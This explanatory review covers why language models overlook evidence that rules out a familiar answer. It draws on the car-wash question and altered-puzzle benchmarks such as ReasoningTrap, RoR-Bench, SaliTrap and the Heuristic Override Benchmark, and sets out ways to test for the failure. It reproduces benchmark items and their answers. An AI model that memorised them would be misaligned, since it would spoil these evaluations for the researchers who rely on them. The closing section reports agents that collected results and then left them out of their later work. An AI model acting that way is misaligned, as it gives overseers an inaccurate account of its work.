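# Overlooked evidence in language models: why step-by-step reasoning leaves out what contradicts a likely answer

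## What it means for a model to overlook evidence

A language model overlooks evidence when information in its context rules out the answer it gives, and its written reasoning leaves that information out. The term describes only this behaviour, not what happened inside the model.

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far, picks one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities at each step. For three tokens, P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂). Each step depends on all earlier tokens, including the user's question and whatever the model has already written.

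A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes it as a run of intermediate tokens. Writing out the reasoning is useful because once a fact is in the chain of thought, every later token can depend on it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. *AdaptThink* (2025) divides such a model's output into a long stretch of exploration, reflection and self-checking; a marker that ends the thinking; and a final solution with only the steps the answer needs. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the solution follows from the thinking, or that the thinking covers everything in the question that matters.

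### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants about a trip to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, tested a similar question in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). It began with "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 100 meters away." and ended with "Should I walk or drive?" With no further instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not give the right answer in any of 20 runs.

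"Walk" is the *expected answer*, the one a model would give if there were no evidence against it. The *decisive evidence* is that the errand is to wash the car, which rules out walking. A *prior* is the probability the model assigns to an answer, or to a reading of the input, before it weighs the evidence. The prior on walking can be estimated by asking about a similar trip that doesn't require a car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a coffee shop ten metres away. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, favoured walking there by 0.9 log-odds, or about two and a half to one, which the paper counts as a weak preference. Priors on readings matter as much. In roughly 70% of the failures that Jo classified, the response treated the question as a problem about distance and never considered what had to be at the destination.

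### Mention and uptake

*Mention* means that the chain of thought states the decisive evidence. *Uptake* means that the answer changes as the evidence requires. A reader can check for mention in a single transcript, but checking for uptake requires a second run, in which the tester changes only the evidence and compares the answers.

The second run is necessary because, as Li and colleagues argue, a model can give the correct answer for different reasons. It may say "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because driving is the safe reply to any walk-or-drive question. If the user is instead going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, a model that used the first reason will say "walk", while one that used the second will still say "drive". Combining mention with uptake gives four outcomes, illustrated here with invented traces.

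| Outcome | Chain of thought (invented) | Answer for the wash | Answer for the gift card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned and used | "The car is the thing that gets washed, so it has to be at the car wash." | Drive | Walk |
| Mentioned, not used | "The car has to be there for the wash. Still, 100 metres takes a minute on foot and parking is a nuisance." | Walk | Walk |
| Used, not mentioned | "The distance is tiny, so time hardly matters. Driving suits this errand better." | Drive | Walk |
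| Neither mentioned nor used | "100 metres is a short stroll. Starting the engine would only waste fuel." | Walk | Walk |

A model that answers "drive" both times shows no uptake either, even though its answer about the wash is correct.

Real responses fall into all four cells of a similar table. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 within the lengthy standing instructions of an interview-coaching product, and scored the recommendation and the statement of the constraint separately. Of 20 runs under one version of those instructions, two recommended driving and stated that the car had to be there, four recommended driving without stating it, five stated it without clearly recommending driving, and nine did neither. Jo did not rerun the question with the evidence changed, so the six correct answers may or may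 not reflect uptake. The model's separate thinking mode was off, so the scores describe only the visible reply. In a manual test from the same study, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", then said that the car had to come along, and reversed itself in its last line. A statement made after the answer does not count as a mention here, because a mention has to appear in the chain of thought, which comes before the answer.

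Two models can fail equally often but in different ways. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 everyday tasks that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The tasks are padded with numbers that invite calculation. Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the problem and declined the task in 27.7% of items, and GLM-5.1 did so in 27.1%. But Gemini-2.5-Pro carried out the task without raising the problem in 49.4% of items, and recognised the problem but complied anyway in 22.9%. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 28.6% and 44.0%. A remedy that only gets a model to mention the problem could therefore help Gemini-2.5-Pro more than GLM-5.1.

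### Registration

The outcome "neither mentioned nor used" covers two different cases. In one, the evidence *registered*, meaning that the model had it available internally, but the model lost it somewhere between taking in the question and writing the answer. In the other, the evidence never registered, so the reasoning could not use it. The invented trace about the short stroll would read the same in both cases. Researchers can show that evidence registered if the model reports it when asked, or if they can read it from the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

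Asking a model is a simple way to test whether it registered a premise, but the test is easy to get wrong. When Jo challenged failed answers with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself in 95% of the runs that had no system prompt. Jo concedes that this question is leading. It supplies the premise that the model may not have registered.

Wu and colleagues used a more neutral probe, asking about the physical fact without the original task. In all four models they re-queried, over 90% of the failures became correct responses. However, they re-queried only cases in which the model had already recognised the trap and complied anyway, so the silent failures remain unexplained. An arguably more important gap is that a correct answer shows the model knows a car wash needs a car, but not whether that knowledge was active while the model was weighing walking against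 driving.

### Evidence on the page and premises the reader supplies

The car-wash question gives the purpose of the trip but doesn't state that the car must be at the car wash, or even where the car is now. Readers infer both without effort. In contrast, the radiology scenarios in Shin (2026), *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, state the decisive evidence explicitly. A written case describes a lung nodule that the model has to assess, along with a second, life-threatening finding such as a tension pneumothorax (air trapped in the chest that collapses a lung).

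What an omission can show depends on whether the prompt states the missing premise. A model might, in some sense that needs testing, fail to take in a stated premise. If the premise is unstated, the model has to derive it, and the derivation may be what failed. Li and colleagues offer a way to tell these apart. In one of their scenarios, about a couch, an added clause says that the couch is far too heavy to carry, which states the prerequisite without giving away the answer. A control version instead adds an equally long clause about the colour of the fabric. If only the first clause changes the decision, the change came from the content of the premise and not from the extra words.

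Giving a model related facts is a poor substitute for stating the premise itself. When Jo told the model that the user's Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, still only 30% of runs recommended driving. A wrong answer to the car-wash question may therefore come from failing to take in the stated errand or from failing to work out what the errand requires, so the question alone is an awkward test of any theory about perception.

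### Where the perception explanation comes from

The *perception explanation* is the hypothesis that strong priors filter out unexpected input before reasoning can work on it. It grew out of an exchange in the comments on a blog post, Sotala (2025), *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. The post collected mistakes that were odd given what else the same models could do. In a story set on a planet whose inhabitants live for centuries, Sotala said explicitly that one character was young, but Claude kept describing the character as having "decades" or "centuries" of experience. In another story, Claude had federal agents with law-enforcement powers pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital.

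Sotala compared these slips to a personal one: deciding to pass the time during a power cut by playing a video game. An old reaction can be "so strongly cached that it temporarily overrides my knowledge". Sotala also allowed that the model may notice the mismatch but fail to act on it. Sotala was about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, arguing that a longer chain of reasoning doesn't help when it goes in the wrong direction.

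One commenter suggested that the failures might be like optical illusions, but in text and unfamiliar to human culture, which would explain why they baffle us. The commenter thought models would need feedback during training to work around them, and that long reasoning training was the only plausible source of that feedback. The commenter later called this "a perception issue" that a model could get around with enough deliberate caution. Sotala objected that an illusion suggests a strange edge case, whereas these failures seemed central to how the models reason. The commenter replied that the severity of the failures was weak evidence against the comparison, because humans have the benefit of evolution and a lifetime of feedback, and a system with neither might be affected far more by the same kind of weakness.

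Sotala finally became less confident that reasoning models would not help, putting the probability at 30% at most, after considering how they might do better. They could learn to check whether anything in a draft was strange or contradicted something already established, and models often recognized such errors once someone pointed them out.

The exchange rests on anecdotes about models that were current in early 2025, and nobody in it tested the perception idea. It also counts against the strict form of the hypothesis. If a second look recovers the input, the filter cannot have destroyed it, and a language model can normally take a second look, because each new token depends on text that still includes the question. At most, the filter kept the evidence out of the first pass. Sotala's examples don't require a filter either. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and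 Goodman, 2026) describes models that stick to learned patterns after the context has shifted, and classes this as a weakness in inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response. On that account, the model may take in the evidence and still respond out of habit.

### The Moses illusion and inattentional blindness

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people say "two", often despite knowing that the man in the story was Noah. In the original experiments of 1981, people answered 52.3% of such distorted questions as if nothing were wrong with them, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. Replacing Moses with an unrelated name such as Nixon eliminated the effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach found that people fell for almost half of the distorted questions even when "can't say" was among the listed answers,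 and that paying for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly. One explanation that fits is partial matching, in which people compare parts of the question with what they remember, and a close enough match brings up the stored answer.

This comparison predicts that a model will make more errors the more closely the input resembles a familiar question, and that some rewording will remove the errors without adding information. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) turn the second prediction into a definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, where a confident wrong answer is a *semantic illusion* if at least one equivalent phrasing, instruction or sampling setting produces the right one. On the car-wash question, opening with the dirty car and mentioning the distance last might produce the right answer. The classic trick questions are now much less useful as tests. *Thinking Fast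 and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that GPT-3-davinci-003 fell for them 72% of the time, while later ChatGPT models were good at detecting the false premise.

In inattentional blindness, focusing on a task keeps people from noticing something else in plain view. About half of viewers counting basketball passes fail to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. If models behave similarly, a narrow instruction should suppress evidence that the same model reports under an open one, with the input unchanged. Shin found this pattern in GPT-4o, which reported the life-threatening second finding in 8% of scenarios when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and in practically all of them when asked for all clinically significant findings. In the car-wash case, the narrow instruction would be the demand to choose between walking and driving, and an open request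 for anything worth considering before the trip should lead the model to mention the car. Shin claims only a gap in reporting. The model may have registered the collapsed lung but written about the nodule because the user asked about it.

Research on people gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) showed people an unexpected red line while they were judging the arms of a cross. They asked whether people had noticed anything unusual, then asked everyone which side the line had been on. Among those who said they had noticed nothing, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Researchers usually class people who give that answer as blind to the line, but as a group they had taken in some information about its location.

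## Testing whether a model notices the detail that changes the answer

A test for overlooked evidence starts with a problem the model already solves. The tester changes one detail so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, and keeps the original problem as a control. People also attempt both versions to check whether the altered one is fair. The model then answers each version many times, and the tester scores separately whether the answer is correct and whether the response mentions the changed detail. Few published test sets include all of these steps, and omitting one usually limits what the result can show.

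### Writing the altered problem

Most testers start from classic puzzles because a puzzle that has circulated for decades has a strong expected answer. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu et al., 2025) uses puzzles that leading models could already solve, taken from online brain teasers and children's puzzle collections. Its test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese. In the original problem of one pair, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

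Seventeen annotators altered the problems under three rules. Each new version had to require a different idea, because models do well when only the numbers change. It had to have only one reasonable answer, which excluded questions such as how to cut a triangular cake into four pieces. It also had to stay as close as possible to the original wording.

Few alterations pass checks of this kind. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini propose five unusual conditions for each of 220 competition mathematics problems, 1,100 candidates in total. Another model and then a human annotator removed those that contradicted themselves, had no solution or left the answer unchanged, and only 84 remained. The full test set, ReasoningTrap, also includes 80 altered logic puzzles, but these are variations on ten puzzle ideas, so they provide less independent evidence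 than 80 unrelated puzzles would.

An edit can also lower accuracy without changing the correct answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding a red herring to problems from a graduate economics exam lowered models' accuracy by about twelve percentage points, even though the problems and their correct answers stayed the same. So a drop of that size after an edit is weak evidence that a model missed a detail.

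One way to deal with this is to add a control problem that has the new logic but doesn't resemble the famous puzzle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) does this for its "unpuzzles", which are well-known puzzles edited until the answer is trivial. On a subset of 64 problems, every model did better when the same trivial problem appeared in a different setting. The models could evidently do the reasoning, but the resemblance to the original puzzle hurt their performance.

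### Human baselines and repeated runs

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with humans. It pairs 30 riddles with near-copies that have no trick. In a typical riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered copy, he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days later.

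Nine models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People showed the opposite pattern, with 100 participants answering 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly, so the altered riddles were not simply confusing. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models invented a trick where a literal reading was enough. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions.

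Many people get the car-wash question wrong too. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive", the correct answer, when they saw the question with two buttons and no other context. A model that answers this question correctly in seven runs out of ten is right about as often as people answering quickly.

The same test shows why one run per model is not enough. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models answered "drive". When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times, only five models were right every time, and 33 were never right. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single run but failed all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 failed the single run and then passed six of the ten repeats.

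Scores also depend on how the runs are combined. Li and colleagues built the *Heuristic Override Benchmark* out of the car-wash question and counted an item as correct only if all ten runs were correct. Under that rule, 14 models scored between 49.6% and 74.6%, compared with 70.3% to 86.0% when averaged over single runs. A model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, passes all ten runs on only about 60% of items. The strict score is useful for judging whether a user can rely on the model, but the average is a better measure of how often the evidence changes the answer.

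### Scoring the answer and the mention separately

Jang and colleagues are among the few who score both. For each run k, a language model acting as judge reads the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning and sets p_k = 1 if the reasoning reflects the conditions in the question, and p_k = 0 if not. The share of runs with p_k = 1 is the *p-score*. The *p-pass@1* is the accuracy among those runs alone:

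p-pass@1 = Σ (correct_k × p_k) / Σ p_k

where correct_k is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Jang and colleagues call p_k a measure of perception. The judge sees only written text, however, so it comes closer to measuring mention than registration.

Multiplying the p-score by p-pass@1 gives the share of runs that both mentioned the conditions and got the answer right. With overall accuracy, we can then calculate the shares for the other three outcomes. The table shows the results for the 80 altered puzzles, based on the published figures, as rounded percentages of runs.

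| Model | Mentioned, right | Mentioned, wrong | Not mentioned, right | Not mentioned, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 63 | 22 | 5 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 37 | 59 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53 | 27 | 1 | 19 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model built on V3) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 71 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 52 | 27 | 0 | 20 |

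With long reasoning, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek R1 almost never fail silently. In the vast majority of their errors, the reasoning addresses the altered condition but the final answer doesn't reflect it. A filter that removes unexpected input before reasoning starts can't explain those errors. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, thinking raised silent failures from 9% to 20%, and such a filter could still explain those failures.

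The judge's standard is generous, since a trace that copies out the question and then solves a different problem could still count as mentioning the detail. It would be more useful to record whether the trace states the detail correctly, misquotes it, states it and then rejects it, or leaves it out. Wu and colleagues come close to this with SaliTrap, which has labels for silent failure, knowing compliance, and responses that start calculating and recognise the problem late. They treat these late recoveries as failures when selecting items. In the published results, though, avoidance, silent failure and knowing compliance add up to about 100%, so the headline avoidance rate apparently counts late recoveries as successes. Test builders need to decide in advance how to score them.

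### What the traces do with the changed detail

The best-known example in ReasoningTrap alters Fibonacci's rabbit problem. In the original, each pair of rabbits produces another pair every month once it has matured, so the number of pairs starts 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. Jang and colleagues made the first pair "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A non-reasoning model gave that answer, but a reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, interpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile", and calculated the Fibonacci numbers.

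Another item includes a statement that the puzzle is not the Tower of Hanoi, the classic exercise of moving discs between pegs. The model took this for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. An algebra problem defines z as a positive real number, but the model treated z as a complex number of modulus 4, as in the familiar version of the problem.

These errors call for different explanations. In the Tower of Hanoi trace, the model described a statement as a typing error, so it must have processed the statement and not just mentioned it. In the rabbit trace, the model also engaged with the condition before replacing it. The algebra error is harder to interpret because the model may have overlooked "positive real", or read it and discarded it without comment, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

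Jang and colleagues sort such traces into three patterns: reinterpreting the question until it fits a familiar one, distrusting the input, and attending to only part of the instructions. To measure how far each trace drifted towards the original problem, they converted every paragraph into a numerical representation of its meaning and calculated the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the altered one. Accuracy hardly changed until that share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In the more advanced reasoning models, the drift tended to worsen as the trace grew longer. The measure captures only resemblance, so it also counts a paragraph as drift if it describes the original solution in order to reject it.

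A model can sometimes reasonably treat an odd condition as a typing error, because people do mistype questions and a helpful assistant often answers the question they meant. Yan and colleagues tested how much of the failure this explains by assuring models that the problems were correct and telling them to follow the literal wording. With that instruction, scores on the altered text problems still averaged 46.9 points below those on the originals, compared with 52.0 points below without it.

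Some models improved more than the averages suggest. On the altered problems, OpenAI's o1 rose from 29.9% to 41.0%, and GPT-4.5 from 26.6% to 37.2%. DeepSeek-R1 gained less than four points. Gemini 2.0 Pro gained eleven, but its score on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models given this instruction often became too strict, for instance questioning what "fair" means when asked whether a game is fair. The assumption that the change is a typing error therefore explains part of the failure, and more in some models than in others. RoR-Bench scores only the final answer, so it doesn't measure how often models mentioned the changed phrase in their reasoning traces.

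### Requirements that the prompt leaves unstated

Unlike the rabbit problem, which states its decisive evidence, the benchmarks that grew out of the car-wash question mostly require the model to infer such evidence.

The Heuristic Override Benchmark has 500 items that combine four kinds of tempting cue (the option is near, quick or cheap, or its name sounds suitable) with five kinds of hidden requirement. Models had the lowest average strict score, 44.4%, on items in which an object has to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They had the highest, 71.6%, on items in which the chosen method can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot. A small hint, such as emphasising the words "my car", raised the overall average from 59.2% to 74.5%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have the knowledge but don't apply it without a hint.

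Each base scenario in the benchmark has a twin without the hidden requirement. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on the twins, and only GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B did better. The average score fell from 69.2% to 50.9%, and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 66.9% to 28.4%. Many apparently correct answers must have come from a preference for the more cautious option, whatever the errand. The size of the drop needs careful interpretation, though, because a twin can leave more room for judgement. For example, driving a short way to buy a gift card is wasteful but still completes the errand.

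The benchmark scores only the recommendation, but Wunderlich also logged the reasoning. Most wrong answers cited the short distance, the saved fuel and the environment without mentioning that the car had to be at the car wash. Among the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was still at home. Sonar justified its one correct answer by claiming that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Wunderlich found that Sonar made the same argument in all ten repeat runs but chose "walk" each time.

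Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models on SaliTrap, objected to the impossible task in 54.8% of items, complied without comment in 31.1%, and noticed the problem but still complied in 13.5%. Tasks in which a tool lacked a necessary property, such as carrying water with the slotted spoon, were generally harder than those that broke an institutional rule, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes. Models also avoided fewer traps when there were more distracting figures.

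These rates don't estimate how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues built the set by giving each candidate item to a strong reasoning model, rewriting the items it handled correctly to make the problem less obvious, and keeping those that produced failures. Every item also contains a trap, so a model that looked for trouble in every request would do well. Adding feasible twins would reveal that habit, as it did for the car-wash items.

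In *MixRea*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) hid the decisive evidence inside short stories. Each of the 2,246 multiple-choice questions poses an explicit hypothetical about a story that also contains a less obvious but relevant cue. Each option names two events, and the right option fits both the hypothetical and the cue. The wrong options include one that contradicts the cue and one that replaces it with something irrelevant, so a model's wrong choice gives some indication of what went wrong.

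Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 21 models, scored 42.8% on consistency, the benchmark's measure of how often a model answers every question about a story correctly. It scored 67.9% on individual questions. Much of the gap is expected because consistency requires three right answers instead of one, though Cai and colleagues interpret it as a sign of unstable reasoning. If errors were independent, a model that is right 67.9% of the time would get all three questions about a story right only 31% of the time.

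Cai and colleagues' breakdown of errors is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the explicit information correctly in 91.4% of cases and the implicit information in 76.5%, and it disregarded the implicit information in 9.4%. Other models disregarded it in up to 20.3% of cases. After reading the explanations for wrong answers, Cai and colleagues concluded that models focused on the explicit question and neglected differences between the options. However, the standard prompt asks for the answer first, so if a model has no separate thinking stage, its explanation comes after the answer and doesn't count as a mention of the detail.

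### Whether longer reasoning helps

On the altered puzzles in ReasoningTrap, switching on thinking reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 67.7% to 37.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73.3% to 52.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way. All the models had instructions to reason step by step, so this compares long reasoning with short reasoning, not with no reasoning.

Jang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models mostly do worse than their base models, but p-pass@1 makes the gap look larger in some pairs. Plain accuracy is the fairer comparison for anyone who needs the right answer. DeepSeek R1 trails V3 by 14 points on p-pass@1 but by only 3 on plain accuracy, because p-pass@1 leaves out runs that don't mention the conditions, and V3 had more of those. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, is slightly behind its base model on p-pass@1 but 8 points ahead on accuracy.

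Long thinking had almost no effect on scores for RoR-Bench's altered text problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with it and 26.8% without it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23.8% with it and 21.4% without it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, however, reports that reasoning models such as o1, o3 and DeepSeek R1 did better on its unpuzzles than the other models. That comparison is between different models, which may differ in much more than the length of their reasoning.

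Longer reasoning helps more clearly when the altered problem needs real calculation. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, gave eight models 20 counterintuitive probability problems, with and without chain of thought. The models averaged 59% accuracy on these, compared with 96% on 50 textbook exercises. All but Mistral Large 3 did better with chain of thought.

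One of their problems reverses the Monty Hall puzzle. In the classic version, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides no prize, and the contestant should switch. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, which the contestant wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if there are two. The door he opens reveals the ordinary sheep.

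If the contestant first picked the golden sheep, which has a probability of 1/3, the host would always reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, also 1/3, the host would reveal the ordinary sheep half the time. If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it. The probability that the first door hides the golden sheep is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, and the contestant should stay. Avena and colleagues found that several models still gave the classic answer, "switch".

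Even where reasoning helps, it may help least on items where one detail changes the answer. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested how well models predict the effects of policies, and found that chain-of-thought prompting multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 in baseline cases but by only about 4.8 in counterintuitive ones. *Wrong and More Confident* found that red herrings reduced accuracy equally in models with and without reasoning. Models without reasoning tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while the answers of reasoning models varied from run to run. A tester can see this difference only by running each item repeatedly.

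Long reasoning gives a model more chances to work out what an unusual condition implies, but also more chances to find reasons to ignore it. ReasoningTrap's puzzles need little working out, which may be why long reasoning hurt performance most there. Testers should run the same model on the same items in both settings before drawing a conclusion about either.

### Models from the second half of 2026

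Published results from the altered-problem tests only cover models up to the first half of 2026. Newer models did better but were still far from solving the tests. On SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8% of the traps, compared with 44.5% for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, compared with 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Models also differed widely on the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to the literal reading, while each of the other eight kept inventing tricks in more than a third of runs. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) likewise found that reasoning models did clearly better on simple problems with varied details, but that their performance varied widely between versions of equal difficulty.

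For later models, the closest evidence comes from SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes the questions as relatively easy for people. The human baseline is 83.7%, from nine people who each answered 25 questions. SimpleBench at one point listed Claude Fable as the top model, with 81.9%. Tabbit's later summary of the leaderboard gives 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

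The best models have caught up with ordinary people on questions of this kind, although a three-point lead over a sample of nine people means little. They still get more than one question in eight wrong. SimpleBench doesn't pair its questions with unaltered versions or score whether a model mentions the key detail, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors involve overlooked evidence. Today's models probably fail less often on RoR-Bench and ReasoningTrap than those of 2025, but how much less is unknown.

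### How these tests mislead

Altering a riddle can leave it with more than one valid answer. Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept one answer per riddle, then found that some items had others. One altered riddle reads "Feed me I live, give me water I thrive", which describes many living things. Accepting valid alternatives raised people's score from 36.7% to 50.5% on the genuine riddles, but only from 77.4% to 80.5% on the altered ones. The contrast between people and models held under both scoring rules, but a smaller effect might not have. Testers can catch most such items by asking several people to answer them before testing any model, and by reading the answers marked wrong.

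Having seen a test item in training can raise or lower a model's score. Fascendini and colleagues checked which riddles models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each riddle and asking for the rest. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The more thoroughly a model had memorised a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version.

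A model can pass the test by memorising the altered question. One trained since the car-wash question went viral may answer "drive" because it has seen the discussion. A new question with the same structure, such as the gift-card errand, helps to expose this. Li and colleagues wrote their benchmark scenarios by hand and searched two large public collections of web text to confirm that none appeared there. Disguising a known problem is less secure. Avena and colleagues found that stronger models named the source of some reworded items.

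GPT-5.2 failed all ten of Wunderlich's runs. But in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of six models on the same question, it answered "drive" and explained that the car had to be at the car wash. The model's name is the same in both tests, so the different set-up, or chance, is a likelier explanation for the change than new training data. A result applies to a model under a particular prompt, answer format and setting, so testers need to report all of them.

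Keyword searches can misjudge whether a model noticed the altered detail. A search for "infertile" would count "temporarily infertile" as a mention of the altered condition, even though the trace misquoted it. A search for "car" near "car wash" would wrongly credit Claude Opus 4.5 with understanding that the car had to make the trip. Keyword searches also miss paraphrases, such as GLM-4.7 Flash's remark that walking would mean pushing or carrying the car.

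A language model can judge meaning better, but its reliability depends on what it has to judge. Li and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between their automatic judge and human annotators on 24,500 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). That judge only had to identify the recommendation. In The Riddle Riddle, agreement was 0.90 to 0.93 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.81 to 0.83 on the type of reasoning behind it. Scoring whether a response mentions the detail is more like classifying its reasoning, so it needs its own check against human readers.

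The judge also needs access to the reasoning. On the ReasoningTrap puzzles, o4-mini has a p-score of 39.8%, compared with 97.3% for DeepSeek R1. OpenAI doesn't release o4-mini's raw chain of thought, so its score may be low only because the judge saw a short answer. When the reasoning is hidden, testers can score whether the answer uses the detail, but not whether the reasoning mentions it.

**Token limits.** When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its accuracy on the altered competition problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. Someone who ran only the altered problems under a tight limit would conclude that the model was good at noticing changed conditions, when the limit had only stopped it from reaching the familiar solution. If the limit ends the run without forcing an answer,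 the test instead underestimates the model, because an unfinished run counts as an error and the model may have been cut off before it mentioned the changed condition. Fascendini and colleagues switched off thinking for Qwen3.5 because its responses kept timing out, and none of their nine models used extended reasoning, so their 50.7% result doesn't show how reasoning models handle the same riddles. Testers should report how many runs hit the limit and score those runs separately.

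## Finding the point at which the evidence is lost

Before evidence can correct an answer, the model has to register it, treat it as relevant to the question, work out what it implies, and change its conclusion. A failure at any of these four stages can produce the same wrong answer, often with a chain of thought that doesn't mention the evidence.

A tester can isolate a stage by asking for its result separately, or by supplying that result and running the question again. If a model still recommends walking after the prompt states that walking would leave the car at home, the failure is in the last stage. If it switches to driving, the last stage works and the evidence was lost earlier. The table applies this to the car-wash question, with invented wording.

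| Stage | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Ask about the fact alone, with the original prompt in view | "What does the user want done?" |
| Relevance | Ask openly for everything that bears on the decision | "List whatever matters for this choice." |
| Implications | State the fact and ask what follows under each answer | "The car needs washing. If the user walks, where is the car?" |
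| Change of conclusion | Supply the implication and the expected answer, and ask whether to keep it | "The current answer is 'walk', but walking leaves the car at home. Keep it or revise it?" |

We learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a model can't work out where the car would be even when asked, it can't have done so in the original run. A model that passes may or may not have worked it out then.

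Some researchers instead identify the stage directly from what the model wrote. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) studies conflicting instructions and classifies each failure by the first step that goes wrong in the reasoning trace: identifying the relevant instructions, deciding which take priority, or carrying out that decision. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compares the passages a model cites with the ones it needed. If they largely match but the answer is wrong, it classifies the failure as one of integration. Both methods are easy to run, but they can't distinguish a fact that the model registered but didn't write down from one it never found.

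### What an audit of transcripts can show

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, counted how often agents, which are language models that call tools and read their output in a loop, collect evidence and then leave it out. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B and worked on tasks in eight scientific domains, ranging from molecular simulation to identifying a compound from its spectra. In 68% of traces, the agents obtained a result and did not incorporate it into their later work. They revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in 26% of traces.

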